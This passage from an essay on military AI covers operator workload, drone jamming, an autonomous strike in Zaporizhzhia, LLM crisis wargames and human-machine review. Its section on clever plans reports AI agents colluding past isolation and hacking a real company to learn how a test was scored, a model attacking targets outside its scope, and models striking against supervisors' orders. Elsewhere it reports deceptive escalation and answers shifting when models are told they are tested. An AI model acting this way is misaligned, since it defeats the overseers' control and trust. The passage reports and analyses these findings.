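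These are upper limits, and real operators fall well short of them. An operator with five such drones is busy for every second of the mission, because each drone takes up a fifth of the available time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. That would allow three drones. (Cummings is the former Navy pilot who later proposed the ladder from skill to expertise.)

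The drones also won't need help in turn. When two need it at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the time each intervention takes, so if a drone waits 15 seconds on average, the answer becomes 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1, which is also three. Waits get longer very quickly as the operator gets busier. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and take 15 seconds on average to handle, the average wait is 15 seconds when the operator is busy half the time. At 80 percent it is a minute, and at 95 percent nearly five minutes.

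Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67 percent. The biggest cause of these waits was operators not noticing that a drone needed them. More automation reduces the waiting, but it also gives operators less reason to pay attention. Even when the drones were so automated that operators only had to handle exceptions, counting the waits lowered the predicted number by 36 percent.

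One way to protect the operator is to let the robots decide whether to interrupt. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that can look at the operator's queue and choose not to join it. This is sensible when the question is about a route. But a robot that needs permission to attack and doesn't ask must either give up the target or attack without permission, and attacking without permission takes the human out of the loop.

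In most measurements, one operator could handle only a modest number of machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command between eight and twelve robots. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a system for supervising inspection drones, each of which needed its operator about every 263 seconds. Clearing a drone to take off took about 5 seconds, flying it by hand about 38, and replanning its route about 51. Those times imply that one operator could supervise roughly nine to twelve drones.

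The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has aimed much higher. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system designed for one operator and up to 250 ground and air robots, though the fleet for the final exercise had 183. The operator saves time by giving one order to many robots. A 15-second order to 20 drones takes less than a second per drone. According to *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots in the field studies, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

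That is an impressive way to move robots around a city but a much less reassuring way to approve attacks, because one order that covers 20 attacks is the bundling that Hill and Gerras describe. The operators of the 400 drones in the earlier example would have to choose between bundling approvals and checking each target whenever many drones found something at once. If 60 drones need a decision in the same minute, 20 operators who spend a minute on each target will take three minutes to check them all. Some targets will have driven off by then, and the unit will have lost those opportunities. But unlike the ship, it won't have been hit because an officer was slow, and it can add operators.

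### When the link fails

Sometimes a person has enough time to decide but no way to send the decision to the weapon. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio, and a jammer drowns out the radio with noise. Jamming gets more effective as the drone nears its target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the operator is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong at the drone. A drone that dives towards the ground may also lose its line of sight to the operator. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds, when the operator most needs it.

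Designers can respond to jamming in ways that leave people with different amounts of control. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers can't disrupt and which keeps a human in the loop until impact. Others lock on to an object the operator has chosen and steer themselves the rest of the way. Outlook India rightly points out that resisting jamming doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person may still choose and approve the target. Jamming takes the decision away from people only if designers respond by having software choose the target as well.

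Keeping a person involved is easiest when the target doesn't move. An operator can mark a building on a photograph before launch, and the weapon can compare the photograph with the image from its camera, as some cruise missiles have done for decades. Keeping a person involved is harder when the targets are tanks that may have moved by the time the drone arrives. The military then has to choose between letting the software select a tank, controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable, and waiting to attack until it has a link.

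### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone of a type called Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target by itself, citing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lays out their evidence:

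- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was sending radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition.
- The computer was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that, according to the experts, showed what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

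The code is the most important evidence because a drone without an antenna might simply be following a preprogrammed route, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita points out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The code suggests that these drones could choose among objects, but it doesn't prove that this drone did so on 6 July, and the evidence comes from one side in the war. New York Times reporters saw Nvidia computers in two other drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings holding up, which seems appropriately cautious.

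If they hold up, people still made most of the decisions. Operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and somebody had trained its software to recognise certain objects. Investigators think the drone then picked out something at the station to hit, probably propane tanks. A lawyer could argue that the operators selected the target and the drone chose only the aim point. In that case, the drone might not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The argument would be much weaker if the operators had sent the drone to a whole district with orders to find fuel tanks.

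The drone never reached whatever target its software had chosen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths are therefore poor evidence that software chooses targets badly. A pilot with a working video link might have cleared the building, or seen the people and turned away. But the pilot might also have carried on, since their commanders had decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

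The Russians presumably left a person out of the last few seconds of the attack because they expected to lose the link to the drone, or wanted to launch more drones than they had pilots. Speed was almost irrelevant, since the petrol station was a fixed target and the operators could have spent a week choosing it.

Ukraine has reportedly used autonomous drones in a similar way. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Those instructions left the drones far more to decide than which tank to hit at a petrol station. On the defending side, Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

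### Repairs that people can undo

Software defence is the best case for taking people out of a fast decision, because attackers move so quickly and defenders can often reverse a mistake. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to run without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs of the kind that hospitals, utilities and other essential services use. The systems had to find the flaws, demonstrate them and patch them without breaking the program. They scored more for working quickly and lost points for inaccurate submissions.

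DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. The average cost per task was about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million.

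Most human teams take far longer than forty-five minutes, but the final tested writing patches, not deciding whether to install them on a running hospital network. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and a partner agency offered another $1.4 million to put the technology to use in essential services. Google DeepMind announced its own patching system, CodeMender, in October 2025. By then the company had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and its researchers still checked every patch before submitting it.

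Installing patches automatically is often a reasonable next step. If a patch breaks a program, the owner can usually restore the old version after an hour of downtime. Some failures are much worse. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Defenders can limit this kind of damage by taking a little more time to test a patch on a few machines first, but there is no way to test a missile launch against an airliner on a small scale.

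Cyber defence therefore supports the view that machines should act first where waiting is harmful and people can correct the mistakes afterwards. This is a narrower conclusion than some advocates draw. Counterattacks on someone else's network don't meet both conditions, even though they happen on the same computers and at the same speed.

### When fast machines meet each other

Speed can also be dangerous. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an American share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. According to the two US regulators that investigated, the program sold in proportion to the volume of trading and ignored price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts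 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss. Economists still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the crash, but nobody intended the crash, and every program may have been working as its owner intended.

Opposing weapons might do something similar. Suppose two states each have an automatic system that strikes any launcher that fires on its aircraft. One state shoots down a drone that has strayed over the border. The other state's system strikes the launcher, and the first state's system treats this as an attack. If each response takes 10 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to understand what is happening, the systems will respond to each other a dozen times before anyone intervenes. In the competition game, this is the case where both sides automate and both end up far worse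 off than if one had held back.

The flash crash ended partly because the exchange automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed. Regulators also had exchanges and brokers cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Two enemies have no shared authority with the power to stop them, and they can't undo a strike that has killed people.

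In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Shares change hands in a fraction of a second, while aircraft and most missiles take minutes to reach their targets, so people have more time to notice. There is also no confirmed case of a war starting this way. Language models have escalated in some simulated crises, but that is a worry about their choices rather than their speed. A gun that can shoot only at incoming missiles cannot answer one attack with a bigger one. The danger comes mainly from letting machines strike back at launchers, bases or ships, and states could leave that decision to people while keeping missile defence automatic.

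### Short of time, or only hurried

A decision is short of time when the enemy or physics sets a deadline that a person can't meet, and missing it does serious harm. A decision is merely hurried when one's own side sets the deadline, or when missing it mainly means losing an opportunity. The cases above divide roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who or what sets the deadline | If nobody decides in time | Result |
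|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at a supersonic missile near a ship | The missile's flight | The ship may be hit | Short of time |
| Firing at a slower missile | The missile's flight | The ship may be hit | Enough time for one missile, perhaps not for several |
| Switching on automatic mode | The captain, usually | The ship keeps its present settings | Plenty of time |
| Choosing a moving target for a jammed drone | The jammer and the target | The target may escape | Short of contact rather than time |
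| Installing a software patch | Attackers | Intruders may get in | Often short of time, but usually reversible |
| Striking back at a launcher or base | Usually one's own commanders | The strike happens later | Mostly hurried |

Ordinary retaliation does not have to be decided in seconds, but there are important exceptions where time is short. Striking back can be urgent if the launcher is about to fire again, and a state that fears losing its nuclear missiles on the ground may have only minutes to decide.

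Decisions about target lists are also hurried. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* reports that Lavender's users often approved a target after only 20 seconds. That is not much longer than the 15 seconds a typical manual decision takes on a ship, although Lavender's users faced no incoming missile.

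## Whether machines can supply military judgment and creativity

Speed doesn't justify giving a machine a decision that people have a week to make. Software that chooses the targets for an air campaign, or plans the whole campaign, has to choose well. Sceptics think it can't, because war requires judgment and creativity, which they say machines lack. Both words are so vague that each side can claim to be right whatever a machine does, so it helps to say first what would prove the sceptics wrong.

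### Four parts of command

Suppose an enemy shells a bridge every night for a month, and then one night doesn't. The general in charge of that sector must do four things, each of which suggests a different test for a machine.

- *Framing the problem.* Why did the shelling stop? The enemy may be short of shells, or may have moved its guns elsewhere. It may also want the bridge intact for an attack of its own. A machine has this ability if it can work out what kind of situation it faces when none of its examples fit, and testers can check by giving it problems whose rules it has never seen.
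- *Inventing a plan.* The general might leave the bridge standing as bait and hide tanks behind the nearest ridge. A plan is creative if other experts hadn't thought of it and it works. Surprise alone isn't enough, since a random number generator can surprise anybody.
- *Weighing aims.* Holding the bridge may cost 300 soldiers, while giving it up may cost a town. Testers can check whether a machine makes such trade-offs consistently, and whether it makes them as its commander would. They can't look up the correct answer.
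- *Abandoning the plan.* The enemy crosses the river ten kilometres downstream, and the tanks are in the wrong place. Here the test is whether the machine notices in time that events don't match its expectations.

Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" mainly for the third of these, but officers tend to use it for all four. A machine could easily be good at some and bad at others.

### Patterns and explanations

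The general has to guess a cause from one odd fact. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Induction, by contrast, extends a pattern. If the shelling has paused ten times before and resumed within two days nine of those times, it will probably resume this time too. That prediction is reasonable, but acting on it would be disastrous if the enemy has stopped because its tanks are about to cross.

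Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, base their case against automated command on this difference. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The nature of war demands decisions based on abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can stand in for the other.
4. So more data and more computing power won't make machines good at command.

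They apply this to small tactical decisions as well as grand strategy. An interview with them on the podcast Angry Planet extended the argument to targeting, under the line "Targeting things is a command decision". James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, makes a similar case in an essay for the think tank CSIS. He adds that nuclear crises provide so little data that a machine would have to learn about them from simulations.

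The claim about war seems right, at least for framing a problem. The claim about machines is weaker, because the way engineers train a system doesn't settle what the trained system can do. Natural selection, for example, produced human reasoning without itself reasoning. A current language model, asked why the guns went silent, will readily generate the explanations above and probably several more. Hunter and Bowen could reply that it is only recombining explanations that people have written down. But officers at a staff college also spend much of their time learning other people's explanations, and if the machine picks the right one as often as a general does, an army has little reason to care how it does so. The argument therefore needs evidence that machines explain unfamiliar situations worse than people do.

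Hunter and Bowen regard a result from mathematics as an even bigger obstacle. Some problems are "undecidable", which means that no procedure can answer every instance of them correctly. Researchers have shown that even the card game Magic: The Gathering can produce such problems, so war surely can too. This rules out a machine that always finds the right move, but no human general has always found it either, and a person or a machine can still make a good guess about a particular bridge on a given night.

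Johnson's point about data also applies to people. No living commander has fought a nuclear war, so human intuition about one comes from history, exercises and theory, all of which machines can read.

### From Go to the F-16

The first good evidence of machine creativity came from games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many experts. The move was creative by the standard above, because AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it only about once in 10,000 times, and it helped the program win.

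In the fourth game, two games after inventing a winning plan, AlphaGo was slow to detect that its plan was failing. Lee played a very unlikely move of his own, the 78th, and AlphaGo answered it badly. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program still rated its chances at about 70 percent after its mistake and didn't register the trouble until around move 87.

In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, a Go program at least as strong as AlphaGo, in 14 of 15 games. He used a trick that another computer program had found by playing more than a million games against KataGo. He slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups while distracting it in the corners, which a decent human player would have spotted. An enemy will look for similar weaknesses in military machines, but the discovery of the trick also shows that a machine can be inventive.

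Air combat is closer to war. In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Both flew simulated aircraft and could use only guns. The program had exact data on its opponent's position at all times, which no real pilot has, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. Hunter and Bowen agree with Goldfarb and Lindsay, who doubt the trials because a simpler threat fooled a program that had adapted to complicated ones.

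The step from simulator to aircraft took about two years. In December 2022 software began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA didn't say who won, but it said that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights and that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, quoted earlier, rode in the X-62A while software flew it, and told the Associated Press that he would trust such software to decide whether to fire.

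Over three flights in May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab had an AI agent called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond dogfighting range, where pilots can't see each other. On the third flight the opponent was a real aircraft. Centaur chose the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire.

These flights show that air combat does not require a human brain, but they provide less evidence about command. The software did not have to work out whether it was in a fight, which aircraft was the enemy or what counted as winning, and it did not have to judge whether the other aircraft was worth shooting down. Most of what it did belongs on the lower rungs of Cummings's ladder, although outmanoeuvring a skilled opponent is surely more than following a checklist.

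### Games without instructions

Aberman runs an AI company, but in *Human Judgment is the Artificial Intelligence Edge* he claims that recognising "the unimagined" still requires original thinking "that only humans provide". This claim is easier to test than Hunter and Bowen's.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes fairly close to measuring this. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by pressing buttons and seeing what happens. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50 percent, which seemed to vindicate the sceptics. On 24 July the foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 percent.

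On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent on its Standard harness and 99.9 percent on its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and handles its replies. The Provider Adapter version used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair figure for comparing models. An army would be just as interested in the 99.9 percent, because it would also build the best supporting software it could. But the gap means that buyers can't judge a system just by which model it uses.

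Astra's scores in these games make it hard to maintain Aberman's claim that only people can handle the unimagined. But a player can press the wrong button and learn from it, whereas a general who misreads the silent guns may lose the army before correcting the mistake. An enemy may also deceive the general and change tactics once the general understands them, while the games involve no deception and their rules don't change in response to the player's understanding. The scores are therefore good evidence of how well Astra can frame an unfamiliar problem, but weak evidence of how well it could do so against an enemy trying to prevent it.

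### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested language models on something more like command by having them run countries in simulated crises. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose among 27 actions, from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack, and a separate model worked out the consequences. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated early on, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare.

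That experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate the teams. The experts and the models often agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference to their choices.

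All of those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended move, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Its 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, and each model played itself once.

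| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. The game sometimes simulated accidents by replacing a model's action with a more violent one. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it was because of such a replacement, although it had already chosen very severe actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

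Some of the models' play was clever. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but once it was using mid-level nuclear options, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Nobody had told Claude to build trust and then exploit it, and its opponents never adjusted, although the pattern was visible in their records. It is debatable whether this counts as inventing a plan, since the models were presumably trained on a lot of Cold War strategy.

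The models were much worse at abandoning a plan. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had failed to turn its awareness of uncertainty into better predictions, then carried on as before. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it predicted restraint anyway and lost on that turn. Payne compares this with human leaders, who also identify risks and fail to act on them.

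In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules of his game partly explain it. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A model that gave ground would therefore usually just have lost more slowly. A real leader might give ground to save a city, but the models had no such reason to concede.

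### How much the set-up matters

A second experiment with GPT-5.2 shows how much an experiment's design can affect its result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers came from CSIS and from Scale AI, the company that promotes "agentic warfare". Each model recommended one option from a short list instead of playing a game. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 escalated to using them nearly two-thirds of the time.

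Longer games account for some of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28 percent, of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rules, the opponents and the deadlines. It would be as misleading to report that a model uses nuclear weapons in 64 percent of crises as to report that it does so in 2 percent.

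The models threatened nuclear force far more often than they used it. Jensen and colleagues found that the combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. The rate also depended on which country the model was advising, averaging 31 percent for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. This difference isn't necessarily prejudice, since countries have different nuclear policies and some threaten early nuclear use.

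The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. That rate is compatible with fairly steady answers, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it on all five runs only about 44 percent of the time (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44). But for 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A president who got such advice would want to know that asking again might have reversed it. Nobody has asked human experts the same questions five times, so we don't know how much steadier they would be.

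The way a question is put can also affect how models respond. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models it tested escalated further when the scenario emphasised coercion. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

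There is still little evidence comparing models with people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. This doesn't mean the models were wrong, since the students weren't commanders and another group of students might have chosen differently.

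Telling a model that it is being tested may also change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and whether civilian deaths would be high or low. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", with a drop for every model.

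The added sentence also changed which factors appeared to influence the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12. Once Chupilkin allowed for the smaller spread of the answers, the weight on civilian deaths had barely changed, and the main difference was less weight on winning and on support at home. An army that tested these models with the sentence and deployed them without it would therefore get advice based on different priorities from those it had approved.

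Simulations are good for comparisons because a researcher can add a deadline or change the country, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the choices change. They can also show that a behavior is possible, such as a model deceiving its opponent without being told to. They can't show how often a model would do the same in a real war, where the software around it would be different and nobody would have written rules that reward escalation. Human wargames have some of the same problems, because they don't put lives at risk either.

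### Clever plans that break the rules

An officer who tells a machine to take a hill by dawn wants an imaginative plan, but not one that sends the troops through a neutral country. The more ways a machine can find to reach a goal, the more unacceptable ones its commander will have forgotten to forbid. The optimists' case therefore depends on machines staying within their orders as well as planning well, and results from 2026 show that machines stay within their orders poorly.

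In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, which is a reason to worry about judging a targeting system by the number of vehicles it destroys.

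The UK's AI Security Institute then tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated network. As The Next Web reported in September, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, through their software suppliers, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so the public version should behave better, and two models are too few to show a trend. Still, the model that did so well on unfamiliar games also went beyond its task more often. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

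These were hacking tests rather than military operations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises the nearest military evidence, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 models in simulated settings. Some models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem.

Soldiers also exceed their orders, and armies sometimes decorate them for it. Hepworth and colleagues' robot ambulance exceeded its limit on detours, and its commander approved afterwards. But a commander has usually trained with a subordinate and has some idea which orders that person would exceed. The commander has much less basis for predicting when a program will disobey if it obeys in 70 percent of runs and attacks a bystander's network in the rest.

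### What a war is for

Sceptics often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that machines can't produce good plans. This looked fairly safe in 2017, when Cummings proposed her ladder, and defensible in 2023, when Hunter and Bowen published their argument. It now looks weaker. Machines have surprised Go champions, flown against fighter pilots and worked out how to play games without instructions, and the US Air Force has experimented with software that drafts plans for its staffs. Nobody has yet shown a machine planning a real campaign better than a good staff, and the evidence on machines' consistency and obedience gives armies reasons to wait. But engineers can work on those faults, and they could measure their progress with the simulated battles that Hill and Gerras propose.

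The other claim is that a machine can't settle what a war is for. Johnson's essay for CSIS lists such questions, including which national interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should seek peace instead of escalating. Suppose two advisers agree on every forecast, including that another year of fighting would recover a lost province and kill 20,000 of their own soldiers. One would fight on and the other would negotiate. They disagree about how much the province is worth, so neither has made a mistake that a better planner would have avoided.

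A machine could help with that choice. It could produce the forecast, show that the government's aims conflict, or predict fairly accurately what voters would prefer. It could even recommend a wiser answer than the president's. But the people who will fight, pay or lose their homes have some claim to have the decision made by someone they can argue with and remove from office. Rulers who answer to nobody already fail to meet that claim, and handing the choice to software wouldn't meet it either. Skill at winning simulated battles doesn't give a machine or a general this kind of authority.

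This argument supports keeping humans in fewer jobs than sceptics might hope. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* distinguishes strategic decisions, which concern large, long-term goals, from operational and tactical decisions, which are narrower and shorter-term. Once a government has decided that a province is worth fighting for, many of the lower-level decisions are about how to fight for it, and a machine might eventually make those decisions better than an officer could.

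The two are not clearly separate, because aims change as a war goes on. The general at the bridge may discover that holding it will mean losing 3,000 soldiers instead of 300. The government might prefer to give up the town rather than accept such losses, and no plan drawn up beforehand will have covered that choice. A machine running the defence would have to detect that its orders no longer fit their purpose, then stop and request new instructions. It would need to abandon a plan and stay within its authority, the two things the models in these experiments did worst.

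## Whether a human and a machine together outperform the machine alone

If a machine planner is clever but doesn't always stay within its orders, pairing it with a person seems a natural remedy. Supporters of a division of labour also expect the pair to do better than either would alone. The usual reason, which Bellotti (2021) gives in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, is that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. Bellotti ran engineering teams at a company that sells AI software to the military. Hill and Gerras doubt that making different mistakes is enough. Simple arithmetic shows when each side is right.

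### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, and is right with probability *p*. A reviewer looks at each answer and can reverse it. Let *a* be the share of the machine's wrong answers that the reviewer reverses, and *b* the share of its right answers that the reviewer reverses. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong. The team's accuracy is therefore

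*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*,

and the team beats the machine only if

*a*(1 − *p*) > *bp*.

In other words, more than half of the reviewer's reversals have to be correct.

A machine that is right 90 percent of the time gets 10 out of 100 vehicles wrong. A reviewer who catches half of its errors (*a* = 0.5) corrects 5 of them. If the same reviewer also reverses one in ten of the right answers (*b* = 0.1), that spoils 9, and the team scores 86 percent, four points below the machine alone. If the reviewer reverses only one in twenty (*b* = 0.05), the team scores 90.5 percent, half a point above the machine alone.

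Rearranging the condition gives *a*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to reverse a wrong answer than a right one.

| Machine's accuracy | *a*/*b* must exceed | If the reviewer catches half the errors, *b* must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 97% | 32 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% |

As a machine improves, the human reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. The reviewer will probably also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

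A reviewer can improve on the machine's results without being more accurate than the machine. Suppose the machine is right 90 percent of the time, and the reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the machine is. If the reviewer overrules the machine whenever they disagree, the reviewer corrects 80 percent of its errors (*a* = 0.8) but reverses 20 percent of its correct decisions (*b* = 0.2). The team is then right 80 percent of the time, the same as the reviewer alone. But if the reviewer steps in only when very sure, *a* might be 0.3 and *b* 0.01, and the team would be right 92.1 percent of the time.

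The reasoning so far treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in war. Suppose the airbase computer recommends firing at 100 aircraft, 90 of them hostile, and an officer with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1 can veto each shot. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that shooting down a harmless aircraft is 10 times as bad as letting a bomber through.

- If the base fires every time, it shoots down 10 harmless aircraft, for 100 units of harm.
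- If it never fires, 90 bombers get through, for 90 units.
- If the officer reviews each shot, the base shoots down 5 harmless aircraft and lets 9 bombers through, for 59 units.

The officer lowers the accuracy from 90 to 86 percent but is still well worth having. Without the officer, the base would do better to switch the system off. On a warship under missile attack, the same officer would do more harm than good, because a wrong veto may sink the ship. In general, the reviewer helps if *a*(1 − *p*) times the harm prevented by correcting an error is greater than *bp* times the harm caused by introducing one.

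The condition is also much easier to meet when the machine offers several options. Suppose it drafts 100 plans, 90 of which would work. A reviewer who catches half the bad plans and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones leaves 81 good plans and 5 bad ones. A plan picked at random from those will work 94 percent of the time, up from 90. Rejecting nine good plans does little harm when 81 others remain, so the reviewer helps whenever *a* is greater than *b*. This may be the best argument for keeping people in planning, where they usually have several plans to choose from and time to read them.

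### Kasparov's amateurs

Chess players were among the first to test human-machine teams in public. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) mentions this match while arguing for human-machine teams, although Deep Blue chose its moves without a human partner.

The next year Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers helped both players avoid tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's skill at tactics no longer gave him much of an advantage.

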